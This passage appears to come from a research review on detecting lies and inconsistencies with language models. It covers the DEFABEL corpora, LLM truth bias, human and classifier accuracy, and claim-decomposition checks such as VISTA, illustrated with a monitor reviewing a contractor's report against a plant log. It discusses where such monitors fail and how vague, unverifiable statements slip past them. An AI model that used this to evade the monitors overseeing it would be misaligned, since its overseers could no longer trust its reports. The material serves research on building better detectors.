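Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying. Lying takes mental effort, so liars might use simpler sentences. They might say "I" less often to distance themselves from the lie, and give fewer sensory details because they have no real memory to draw on. In *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024), Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger tested 128 features of this sort on the first corpus. They measured how strongly each feature $x$ was related to deception with a point-biserial correlation, which relates a number to a yes-or-no label:

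$$r=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{deceptive}}-\bar{x}_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{deceptive}}\;n_{\text{honest}}}{n(n-1)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation over all $n$ texts. None of the correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, 13 features passed the usual threshold, and about six would be expected to pass by chance alone. The strongest correlation was −0.095, which in this corpus means the averages for deceptive and honest texts differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

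Velutharambath and colleagues repeated the analysis on all three corpora and again found no significant correlation. They did find some significant correlations in four older English collections, but the signs of lying differed from one collection to the next. A standard score for "authentic" language correlated with honesty in two sets of opinion essays and, very weakly, with lying in a set of single sentences.

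Classifiers did no better on the new corpora. The researchers trained four conventional classifiers on the verbal features, fine-tuned models of the BERT family on the raw texts, and prompted language models without training them for the task. They tested every model on topics that the training texts had not covered. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 53% on the English texts and from 46% to 55% on the second German corpus. Those test sets had only 150 and 192 texts, so guessing could easily produce any of these scores. On the first German corpus, the fine-tuned model labeled every text deceptive and scored 57%, the share of deceptive texts in the test set. The same method reached 78% on one of the older sets of opinion essays, but the researchers suspect it did so by learning quirks of how those essays were collected.

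The earlier German study had a similar outcome. Its fine-tuned model classified every text as deceptive in nine of ten training runs. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger relative of Mistral-7B, scored 55% on the texts used for development and 51% on the held-out texts, the same as random guessing.

### Truth bias and its reversal

The simplest prompt in the 2025 experiments included a warning that a writer could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. The models still judged most texts honest. On the larger part of the English corpus, Mistral-7B flagged 23% of the deceptive texts, GPT-4o-mini 12%, Llama 3.1 8B 9% and Qwen2.5-14B 2%.

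Velutharambath and colleagues then tried longer prompts. A detailed version told the model to look for internal contradictions, vagueness, strategic framing and emotions that didn't fit. Another version also told it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The table gives results for the 150 held-out English texts. The researchers did not run the simple prompt on the two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

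| Model | Prompt | Deceptive texts flagged | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple | 9% | 16% |
| | Detailed | 23% | 29% |
| | Detailed, step by step | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple | 5% | 1% |
| | Detailed | 19% | 15% |
| | Detailed, step by step | 57% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Simple | 15% | 12% |
| | Detailed | 10% | 14% |
| | Detailed, step by step | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Detailed | 12% | 11% |
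| | Detailed, step by step | 17% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Detailed | 12% | 8% |
| | Detailed, step by step | 16% | 16% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller models flag far more texts as deceptive, and Mistral-7B went from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost everything. The larger models kept their truth bias. In every row, though, the model flagged honest texts about as often as deceptive ones, so the prompts changed how many texts the models flagged but did almost nothing to help them tell the two apart. The widest gap was GPT-4o's 17% against 8%, or 13 texts against 6.

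The researchers summarize performance with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is the average of two values, one calculated for deceptive texts and one for honest texts. Adding examples to the prompt did not consistently improve results on these corpora, even when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the text being judged. The best averages were between .53 and .57, compared with about .50 for random guessing.

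The one exception is Mistral-7B's score of .73 on the first German corpus, with similar examples and step-by-step reasoning. In that run the model called every text deceptive, so its recall for deceptive texts was 100% and its precision was about 57%, the share of deceptive texts in the set. Those two figures give an F1 of .73 for deceptive texts, which was published as the overall score. The model recognized no honest texts, so its F1 for them was zero and the true average is about .37.

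### The reasons Mistral-7B gave

These scores show that the models failed, but not what they responded to. The reasons that Mistral-7B gave under the simple prompt offer some evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues grouped those reasons automatically, named each group by hand, and concluded that the model treats factual accuracy, emotional tone and personal expression as signs of honesty.

For missed lies, the counts only weakly support the accuracy part of this conclusion. Mistral-7B missed 1,367 deceptive texts across the three DEFABEL corpora. (The published table swaps the labels for missed lies and false alarms, but the totals show which is which.) In 99 of these cases (7%), its explanation referred to accurate claims, common beliefs or scientific facts. In only 10 it fell under "consistency and coherence", and in another 12 it referred to a lack of contradiction. Explanations referring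 to an honest tone (403 texts) or truthful intent (334) were far more common.

An honest tone is a surface feature of a text, so the reasons the model cites for missed lies support the surface explanation. The reason "consistency and coherence" was much more common in other collections. It accounted for 148 of 792 missed lies in a set of texts about people's plans for the coming week. General knowledge can hardly confirm or refute such plans, so the model may cite coherence mostly when it has no facts to cite.

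The false alarms favor the plausibility explanation. Mistral-7B wrongly labeled 115 honest writers as dishonest across the three corpora, and in 98 of those cases it cited misinformation or a misrepresentation of facts or science. The surface explanation would not lead us to expect this, because a fluent, sincere argument for a misconception should read as well as any other.

However, accusations of this kind were rare. In the first German corpus, 655 texts argued for false statements, but Mistral-7B flagged at most 56 texts of any kind, so it left at least nine in ten of the 655 unflagged. It may have recognized some of these as false and excused them. The prompt had told the model to allow for honest mistakes, and the reasons for 244 missed lies across the three corpora fell under "misunderstanding or misrepresentation".

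In other cases, Mistral-7B doesn't seem to have checked the facts at all. Besides the deceptive text about water in camels' humps, the researchers printed three more on the same subject. One honest writer argued that the humps store fat, another that they store water, and a deceptive writer argued for fat. Mistral-7B accepted all of them as honest and described both the fat and the water as accurate information. A detector that compared the claims with a settled view of camels would have rejected either the fat or the water. The researchers describe the model as parroting the writers' claims. At most, it was assessing whether each text would be believable to someone with no other information.

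All of this assumes that the models' stated reasons were related to their verdicts. The simple prompt put the verdict before the reason. When GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered in that order, their reasons omitted the labels that had influenced their verdicts.

### Facts in place of beliefs

Comparing collections avoids that problem because it relies only on the verdicts. One of the older English collections contains single sentences, half true and half plausible lies, on subjects the writers chose. A lie in that collection is normally a false sentence, so checking facts can help a detector find it. With the same simple prompt, 94% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini flagged in that collection were lies, compared with 48% in the English DEFABEL corpus, which is no better than picking texts at random. GPT-4o-mini received no examples from either collection, so it can't have learned the quirks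 of either from the prompt.

This is the study's best evidence for the plausibility explanation, but the collections also differ in other ways. The single sentences average nine words, while the DEFABEL arguments average about 90. Facts can't fully explain the results either, because Mistral-7B scored 62% on held-out opinion essays about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, which contain far less that can be checked.

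In the German study by Velutharambath and colleagues, some prompts directed Mixtral 8x7B's attention to facts by asking whether the argument was factual as well as whether it was deceptive. Accuracy fell from 55% to 52%. When the task was presented as a dialogue, accuracy fell from 44% to 38%, and the share of deceptive texts that the model caught fell from 34% to 11%. Considering the facts evidently didn't help it judge honesty. But most of the texts defended false statements, so a model that recognized the falsehoods and took them for lies should have flagged more texts, not fewer.

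They also tested the reverse confusion, in which the truth of a claim affects a judgment that should not depend on it. Each model had to say whether an argument supported its statement. The intended answer was always "yes", because all the arguments had been written to support their statements. A small model called mDeBERTa recognized the support in 81% of arguments for true statements and 70% of arguments for false ones. Mistral-7B scored 76% on both. Whether the writer was lying changed either model's score by no more than two points. Knowledge of the world may therefore influence a judgment about something else, but only mDeBERTa showed this effect.

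*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can distinguish fact from belief, without involving lies. In part of the test, a user states a belief and the model must acknowledge that the user holds it. Models often treat a false belief as an error to correct. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, reports tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions. When the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, from over 90% to 14.4%.

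A model that can't distinguish "this is false" from "you don't believe this" is likely to have trouble recognizing an honest mistake. The comparison with lie detection is loose, however, because detecting lies means judging what somebody else believes, and models are better at that. *Belief in the Machine* reports 80.7% accuracy on other people's beliefs and 54.4% on beliefs stated in the first person.

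### From written arguments to the contractor's chat

The DEFABEL texts are short arguments that people wrote to order, with little at stake. They come with no earlier turns or log, and the detector knows nothing else about the writer, so even a good consistency check could only compare sentences within the same text. The corpora can therefore show a detector judging accuracy when it should judge belief, but not whether it would rely on general knowledge when a record is available. The plausibility explanation attributes that second mistake to a detector that accepts 3.1 bar even though it has the plant log.

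The language models in these corpus experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. Newer detectors with better evidence can perform much better. In a study by Cooney and colleagues, a judge that read the private reasoning of models trained to lie reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, while detectors that used the models' internal activity or answer probabilities scored between 50% and 65%. The comparison favors the judge, because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. Still, the judge had direct evidence of what the speaker believed, which a DEFABEL text doesn't provide.

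Newer models don't always lean toward trust either. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), Qwen 32B received a verified record and had to decide whether a source was honest or lying. It recognized lying sources about 94% of the time but honest ones only 76% to 84% of the time. When the prompt included the answer, the model was right at least 96% of the time, so it had little trouble understanding the question.

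## The case that the words often carry no sign of a lie

The surface and plausibility explanations both attribute missed lies to flaws in the model. A more pessimistic explanation is that the words often don't contain enough information to reveal a lie. A contractor who spent Monday at the plant can write "I inspected all six pumps on Monday", and so can one who never went. Even a better model couldn't detect the lie from that sentence alone.

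The argument has three premises. The detector sees only the words. Words that liars and honest speakers are equally likely to use are no evidence either way. Skilled liars mostly use such words. If all of this is true, there is a limit to accuracy that no detector can exceed. When half the statements are lies, the limit is

$$A_{\max}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\max\{P(s\mid\text{lie}),\;P(s\mid\text{honest})\}$$

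The sum covers every possible statement $s$. For each one, the best possible detector answers "lie" if liars make that statement more often than honest speakers do, and "honest" otherwise. If both groups make every statement equally often, the detector's accuracy is limited to 50%, the same as guessing. If 80% of what each group says consists of statements that both make equally often, and the other 20% consists of statements that only that group makes, the limit is 60%.

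The premise about skilled liars is empirical and may hold for some speakers and subjects but not others. The premise that the detector sees only the words fails when it can also see a record, such as a log. Its accuracy then depends on how often honest speakers and liars produce each combination of statement and log entry, and the liar doesn't control the log. Suppose an honest contractor reports the logged pressure 98% of the time, while one who invents a reading matches it 10% of the time. Even if the two sets of readings looked identical, a detector that flagged every mismatch would be right 94% of the time on an equal mix of honest and invented reports. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) observe that catching a lie outside the laboratory often takes time and either objective evidence or information from a third party.

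### How well people do without a record

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged lies and truths told by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, about 40 judges each saw or heard 16 strangers make one statement, usually on video and lasting less than a minute. The judges had to decide on the spot, without training or aids.

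They were right 54% of the time on average. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they had a truth bias too. Accuracy varied little between groups. Half averaged between 50% and 58%, and the best averaged 73%. Groups differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they told lies from truths, and the more trusting groups were neither more nor less accurate.

Individual judges hardly differ in how well they detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which the best judges scored about 75%, no higher than lucky guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011) also note in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* that accuracy changes little from one setting to another.

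People's scores at detecting lies fall in a narrow range. They should vary more if some people could recognize the signs of lying and others couldn't, which suggests that the statements themselves limit the scores. But the range would be just as narrow if everyone missed the same signs. Poor scores therefore can't establish that the signs are absent, though a single detector that reliably does better is enough to show that they exist.

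### Weak signs and what they add up to

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reports that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue of lying that people can detect. Even the weak cues in the literature may be less reliable than they look. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* reports evidence that researchers left out non-significant findings and had much freedom in coding the cues.

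The strength of a cue can be converted into an accuracy. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use the formula

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the average lie and the average truth on that cue, measured in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that falls below $x$. Earlier research with word-counting software found an average $g$ of 0.26 for single cues, which gives an accuracy of 55%. The presence of details that somebody could verify has a $g$ of 0.49, or about 60%.

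Weak cues can still add up, so the weakness of each cue does not by itself show that the words are uninformative. If cues are independent, their combined $g$ is the square root of the sum of their squared $g$ values. Twenty-five independent cues of 0.26 would have a combined $g$ of 1.3 and an accuracy of 74%. Real cues overlap, so reaching that accuracy would take more of them. The DEFABEL corpora, where no cue was significant, may have had little to combine.

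### What trained classifiers find

Classifiers can combine many cues at once. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on programs that label people's statements truthful or deceptive from the text alone. They pooled results for 3,653 trained or prompted models on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for an equal mix of lies and truths.

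Classifiers detect lies with accuracy 20 percentage points higher than people's, though the two have mostly been tested on different material. *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini, 2025), a small study, compares them on the same 32 genuine and 30 deceptive interviews. Untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Classifiers reached 69.4% with cues taken from psychological theories of lying, and 77.3% with features that software extracted automatically.

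If the 74.4% measures signs of lying, the pessimistic explanation is wrong about most of the material researchers have studied. But part of that figure clearly reflects something else. The most reused datasets, which appear in 74 of the 289 reports in the review, contain genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier can do well on them by learning how the two groups write, whether or not anyone is lying.

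Another problem is that researchers often can't verify the labels. Only 36 reports used lies that researchers could verify, for example by asking people to describe a video. In 110 reports, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher with these unverifiable labels, after adjustment for other features of the studies. The origin of the data mattered more, with an adjusted accuracy estimate of 62% for in-person experiments and 80.5% for online ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they supply more training data.

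The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between datasets. The share was 35% before they accounted for the studies' methods and 87% afterwards. They take the second figure as a sign that accuracy depends heavily on dataset features they had not coded. That may well be true, but the 87% is hard to trust. Accounting for methods should normally leave less variation to explain, yet the estimated variance between datasets rose from 0.29 to 2.73. The same analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8% for datasets with the least reliable labels, far worse than guessing. The researchers warn that this prediction mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of where the data came from.

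A more direct test is to run a classifier on a dataset it didn't learn from. This lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, so most of what classifiers learn seems to carry over to at least some other data. But Loconte and colleagues cite classifiers that detected deceptive opinions and did no better than chance on deceptive intentions. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models in the review on a separate dataset.

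*The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) should make such tests easier. It puts 41 public datasets, with 387,995 statements in total, into a common format. It also records who made each statement, so researchers can avoid training and testing a classifier on statements by the same person. The archive has the same weaknesses as the field, since 95.5% of the statements are in English and more than half of the datasets have labels that nobody can verify for individual statements.

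Loconte and colleagues argue that their average reflects a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because methods in which people code statements by hand average 70% or 71%. But an average doesn't establish a ceiling, since the formula for $A_{\max}$ gives a different value for every kind of speaker and subject. An average of 74% could come from some datasets where the words reveal almost nothing and others where they reveal a great deal. The methods could also have similar averages because researchers tested them on similar material.

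Large language models gain little from this signal with prompting alone. In the adjusted comparison, they did 1.2 points worse than older methods such as logistic regression, while smaller BERT-type models did 3.5 points better than those methods. Researchers usually trained the BERT-type models on examples of lies and truths but mostly just prompted the large ones. The estimate for large language models comes from only 12 reports.

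### Several statements by one speaker

Nearly all of these classifiers judge each statement by itself. *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), a blog post published in August, describes one author's experiment that added other statements by the same person. The experiment uses the Miami University Deception Detection Database, which contains videos of 80 people. Each person made four statements: an honest and a false claim to like someone, and an honest and a false claim to dislike someone. People who watched the videos judged 51.8% of the statements correctly.

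Ministral-3-8B, a small model trained only to predict text, was given the transcripts. Its internal activity was used to train two classifiers, one for the positive statements and one for the negative ones. On statements held back from training, the classifiers got 238 of 318 right, or 74.8%. The transcripts must therefore have contained signs that the viewers missed, even though they could also see and hear the speakers.

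Next, the author paired an honest statement with a false one by the same speaker, both positive or both negative, and had the method pick the lie. It was right for 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger reasoning model, read the same kind of pairs and got 110 right (69.2%). This suggests that, at least in this material, some of the errors come from the detector.

Much of the improvement from 74.8% to 87.4% comes from the question being easier. Under the assumptions behind the earlier formula, a detector that gets 74.8% of single statements right should get $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$ of pairs right, or about 83%. The other four or five points could come from comparing a speaker with themselves, but with only 159 pairs they could also be luck.

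In the last step, the author added the speaker's other two statements, labelled as true or false, and the score rose to 149 of 158 (94.3%). The author calls this result provisional because information from the test data may have leaked into training.

Even if the 94.3% holds up, the method doesn't seem to detect lying itself. The features that distinguished false praise from honest praise were unrelated, or even slightly opposite, to those that distinguished false criticism from honest criticism. The author concludes that the classifiers pick up how the speaker really feels about the other person. Someone who secretly likes the person they are criticizing may let some warmth show, but a contractor who falsely claims to have read a pressure gauge has no obvious equivalent feeling to reveal.

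### Questions, answers and an affidavit

An early study of dialogue used the American television game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. The host read out a signed affidavit with facts about the real person, and four judges then questioned the contestants and voted. The two imposters could lie, but the real person had to answer truthfully. In a paper also titled *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2024) transcribed 150 of these games from the 1950s and gave GPT-4 the affidavit and the conversation.

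They asked GPT-4 directly who the real person was. They also had it make four checks on each exchange before it chose. One was whether the answer agreed with the affidavit, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The others were for ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths.

| Who chose, and how | Games right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Human judges in the studio | 40% or 41.3% (the paper gives both) |
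| GPT-4, asked directly | 34.7% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 32.0% |
| GPT-4, with all four checks | 39.3% |
| With the affidavit check left out | 34% |
| With the half-truth check left out | 32% |
| With each exchange checked in isolation | 36% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the judges when it made all four checks, and the check against the affidavit seems to have helped. The differences are small, though. With all four checks, GPT-4 got 59 games right, and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

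The affidavit was also a weak record for this purpose. A record is most useful when the liar doesn't know what is in it, but the imposters had heard the affidavit and could fit their answers to it. The judges sometimes had more evidence than GPT-4 to compare with the affidavit. In one game, all four judges recognized a racing driver by a Southern accent that fitted the affidavit, while GPT-4, which had only the transcript, chose somebody else.

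The half-truth check mattered most because of the game's rules. The contestants received $250 for every wrong vote, so the real person also wanted to fool the judges but was not allowed to lie. The obvious tactic was to give short, true but incomplete answers. In Hazra and Majumder's published examples, GPT-4 treats such answers as a sign of the real person and long, confident ones as a sign of an imposter. A monitor that applied the same rule to the pump chat would count the contractor's evasiveness as evidence of honesty.

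### What a conversation adds

Conversation undermines the premise that the detector has only words that an honest person might equally have written, partly because a conversation contains several statements by one speaker. A monitor might learn nothing from a long account of Monday by a talkative contractor, but a good deal from one by a contractor who usually writes five words. If the plant's logs have since confirmed or refuted some of the contractor's earlier reports, the monitor would also have labelled examples like those used in the Miami experiment.

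Questions help because they reduce the speaker's control over what to mention. The writer of a single text can leave out whatever is awkward, but someone asked which pump they inspected first must answer or visibly avoid answering. Loconte and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 71% for interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding, compared with 56% for standard interviews. The achievable accuracy therefore depends partly on the questions, which a monitor that only reads cannot choose.

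Specific answers also commit the speaker to claims that can be checked against each other. Ten specific claims make 45 pairs, and a contradiction in any pair is evidence that something is wrong. An honest speaker with a good memory avoids contradictions without trying, because all the claims describe the same events. A liar has to remember what they have already said and make each new claim fit. The contractor's claim about Monday shows no sign of being false by itself, but a reader can catch it if the chat also mentions the trip to another city.

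Borgese and colleagues describe a theory that liars avoid details others could verify while keeping their story plausible. A contractor who writes only that the pumps are fine gives the detector little to compare, so the pessimistic argument applies again. When the contractor does name a day and a pressure, the evidence is in the conversation and the log, and the detector has to compare the two to catch the lie.

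## The case that models can check consistency when set up to do it

A language model may be able to compare a claim with an earlier turn or a log entry. According to the set-up explanation, detectors miss false statements because nobody told them to make the comparison, gave them the record, or let them reason before answering. A detector that has only the contractor's chat and must reply with one word lacks all three. If this explanation is right, the same model should catch far more false statements once it has the instruction, the record and room to reason. Results will also depend on the model, because Tu and colleagues found that strong judges use extra material more selectively than weak ones.

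### A consistency check on the contractor's chat

The check begins by splitting each turn into single claims, a step researchers call claim decomposition. "I inspected all six pumps on Monday" contains two claims. The contractor states that they inspected every pump on Monday and takes for granted that the plant has six.

The detector then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "I" becomes "the contractor". If the chat takes place on Thursday 12 March, "Monday" becomes Monday 9 March, and "the inspection" in turn 7 becomes the inspection from turn 1. Without this step, the detector might compare claims about different days or attribute the manager's statements to the contractor.

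Each claim goes on a list of the speaker's commitments, and the detector compares every new claim with the list and the log. A claim is supported if some item confirms it, contradicted if some item rules it out, and unsupported if no item does either.

| Turn | Claim after rewriting | Relevant item | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant has six pumps | The log lists six pumps | Supported |
| 1 | The contractor inspected all six on Monday 9 March | None so far | Unsupported |
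| 4 | The contractor spent all of Monday 9 March in another city | The inspection claim from turn 1 | Contradicted |
| 7 | Pump 4 read 3.1 bar during the inspection | The log shows 2.1 bar | Contradicted |
| 9 | Pump 2 sounded rough during the inspection | None | Unsupported |

The comparison in turn 4 depends on the unstated fact that nobody can inspect a pump in person from another city, so a program that only searched for opposite words would miss the contradiction. Small errors in the early steps also affect the comparison. If the detector shortens "all of Monday" to "Monday", the contradiction disappears, because the contractor could have inspected the pumps in the morning and traveled in the afternoon.

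### VISTA

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, automated a similar procedure. They designed it for chatbots that answer questions from a retrieved document, so it looks for unfounded statements and makes no judgment about lying. A language model works through the conversation one turn at a time:

1. It splits the turn into claims. It can see the earlier conversation at this stage, which helps it fill in names and spell out what the speaker takes for granted.
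2. It compares each claim with the document and with a store of claims from earlier turns, and labels the claim verified or unverifiable.
3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, abstention (such as "I don't know"), and out of scope, which covers opinions and personal experience.
4. It adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and moves on to the next turn.

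Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with simply asking the same model, in a single prompt, whether a turn contained anything the document didn't support. They tested both methods with eight models on four collections of dialogues, and VISTA was more accurate in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama 3.1 70B. On FaithDial, the largest collection, VISTA raised accuracy from 55.5% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-V3, from 64.7% to 79.5% for GPT-5, and from 35.9% to 75.7% for Qwen3-32B. On AIS, another collection, GPT-5's accuracy rose by less than three percentage points.

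The comparison slightly favored VISTA, because only its prompts contained worked examples. Without them, VISTA's accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial fell to 70.2%, still about 15 points above the plain judge. Removing the earlier conversation from the first stage instead lowered accuracy to 77.2%. Removing the store of earlier claims made no difference, apparently because the document alone was enough to judge most claims. The results are good evidence that models check claims against a document more accurately when they take them one by one, but little evidence of how well models check speakers against their own earlier words.

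Splitting turns into claims may help people too. Three linguistics students labeled 888 claims from 227 turns, and their verdicts differed from the original labels on about a quarter of the turns. In 87% of those cases, the students found something unverifiable in a turn that had originally passed. The researchers acknowledge that different instructions could also explain this.

### Contradictions in 500 dialogues

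Only eight of those 888 claims were contradicted, so Lewis and colleagues needed other material to test whether models notice contradictions. They took 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without from *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024). Earlier collections had relied mainly on contradictions that people wrote on purpose or a program assembled from existing sentences. Sato and colleagues instead had eight chatbots continue conversations that ended in a follow-up question, and asked three crowd workers whether each reply contradicted what the same speaker had said earlier. In one dialogue, a speaker says they hurt a toe doing ballet. When the other asks about ballet practice, one chatbot, replying as the first speaker, says it has never done ballet.

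The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for finding the contradictions. A detector that labeled all 500 dialogues contradictory would score 66.7.

| Model | Claims checked without the dialogue | Claims checked with the dialogue | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

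In the first column, the model checked claims against the store of earlier claims but could not see the conversation itself. GPT-5 found 38 of the 250 contradictions this way. It found 216 when it could also read the dialogue, and 217 as a plain judge, with fewer false alarms (20 instead of 36). Because the model was the same throughout, this strongly supports the set-up explanation. It also shows that an elaborate procedure can do worse than a simple question if it withholds information the model needs.

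Llama 3.1 8B's score of 67.0 as a plain judge is misleading, because the model called 455 of the 500 dialogues contradictory, including 219 of the 250 that were not. No version of the procedure made it a useful detector, so a good set-up can't make up for every weakness in a model.

The three models in between did best when given both the claims and the dialogue. The store of earlier claims mattered more here than on FaithDial. When the researchers removed it but kept the dialogue, DeepSeek-V3's F1 fell from 72.7 to 50.0 and GPT-4o's from 82.0 to 76.2, while GPT-5 lost only one point. Lewis and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble finding the relevant commitment in a raw conversation and benefit from having it already extracted.

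#### One brother or two

Lewis and colleagues explain why the dialogue matters with two claims about the assistant's brother: that he lives in the city and that he lives out of town. On a list, both could be true, because the assistant might have two brothers, but in the conversation they clearly concern the same man and so contradict each other. The contractor's claims depend on context in the same way, since being in another city on Monday is a problem only if both turns refer to the same Monday.

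Missing context can't be the whole reason for GPT-5's low score, because GPT-4o scored 72.7 without the dialogue. The instructions may have contributed. They define a contradicted claim as one the document rules out, but these dialogues have no document. They also exclude personal experience, which could easily include a claim about where someone's brother lives. GPT-5 may have followed the instructions more literally than GPT-4o did.

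People also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In another of Sato and colleagues' examples, a speaker says they had a promising interview that day, and the chatbot continues, "they called me back to set up an interview." The two statements conflict only if both refer to the same interview. When at least one worker saw a contradiction in a chatbot's reply, the other two agreed only 30.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for contradictions that people had written.

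The collection leaves out replies that only one of the three workers considered contradictory, so the 500 dialogues are probably clearer than ordinary conversation. Some of the contradictions are also cruder than those a liar would produce. One chatbot wrote that it had visited a place before and that the place was in a country it had never been to. Seven of the eight chatbots contradicted themselves in this way in at least 8% of their sampled contradictory replies, while people did so in none of the 200 contradictions they wrote.

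Speakers also correct themselves. If the contractor writes, "Sorry, I meant Tuesday," the detector should replace the earlier commitment rather than report a conflict. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes a test of six engineered conversations containing explicit corrections like this one, reversed statements and mismatched numbers. A GPT-4o judge averaged an F1 of only 47.8 on that test, but six conversations are far too few to establish how good the judge is.

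### Time to reason and an invitation to object

A conversation can also contain contradictions that don't show up in any single pair of statements. For example, any two of the statements "A is north of B", "B is north of C" and "C is north of A" could be true together, but all three cannot. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models contradictory lists of directions and distances between made-up places. They asked the models to work out where one place lay relative to another, and to answer "inconsistent" if the information conflicted. The table compares how often the models answered "inconsistent", over 380 questions, with how often they got the east–west direction wrong in a similar test with consistent lists.

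| Model | Contradictions noticed | Errors when the list was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.95% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 72.7% |

The first three are reasoning models, and they noticed far more of the contradictions. GPT-4o missed 85% of them, even though it had received the instruction and all the information. The error rates suggest this is because a model that can't combine a long chain of directions correctly has little chance of noticing that the chain leads back to the wrong place. GPT-4o did much better on the dialogues, where it only had to compare two statements.

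The 98.95% score for o4-mini is impressive, but every list in that test was contradictory. The test therefore couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 freely downloadable models without inviting them to object. They gave the models a chain of rules such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2", along with the fact that X0 holds, then added a separate premise that X2 was false. The models had to say whether the last item in the chain was "true", "false" or "indeterminate". The researchers counted only "indeterminate" as correct.

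Six of the seven models without reasoning training never gave that answer, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, gave it once in 320 attempts. All seven had followed a consistent chain of 128 rules without a mistake. The nine reasoning models did better, but their scores ranged from 7.5% (Gemma 4 12B) to 72.5% (gpt-oss-20b and a small DeepSeek model).

These results fit the view that models often need time to reason before they detect a conflict, but they don't show that the other models were unable to detect one. The prompt gave no instructions for conflicting premises, and the models without reasoning training had room for only a short reply. Islam and colleagues also point out that "True" is a defensible answer, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply everything. The behavior is still worrying for monitoring, because a detector that follows a valid-looking chain of statements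 and ignores the one that contradicts it would fail to flag the contractor's account of the inspection despite the trip.

### Leaving the comparison to a solver

A separate program can make the comparison for the language model. In *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) used a constraint solver, a program that finds every combination of values that satisfies a set of rules. They applied it to task-oriented dialogues (TODs), in which an assistant helps a user with a task such as finding a restaurant in a database.

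In their example, the database has two Spanish restaurants, Taberna and Espana, and a Lebanese one called Beirut. The user asks for Spanish food. The assistant replies that three restaurants serve it, and later recommends Beirut. The method treats "three", "Spanish", "Lebanese" and other such values as variables and applies rules to them. If $x$ is the number of Spanish restaurants the assistant gave, one rule is

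$$\left|\{\,i \in \text{database} : \text{food}_i = \text{Spanish}\,\}\right| = x$$

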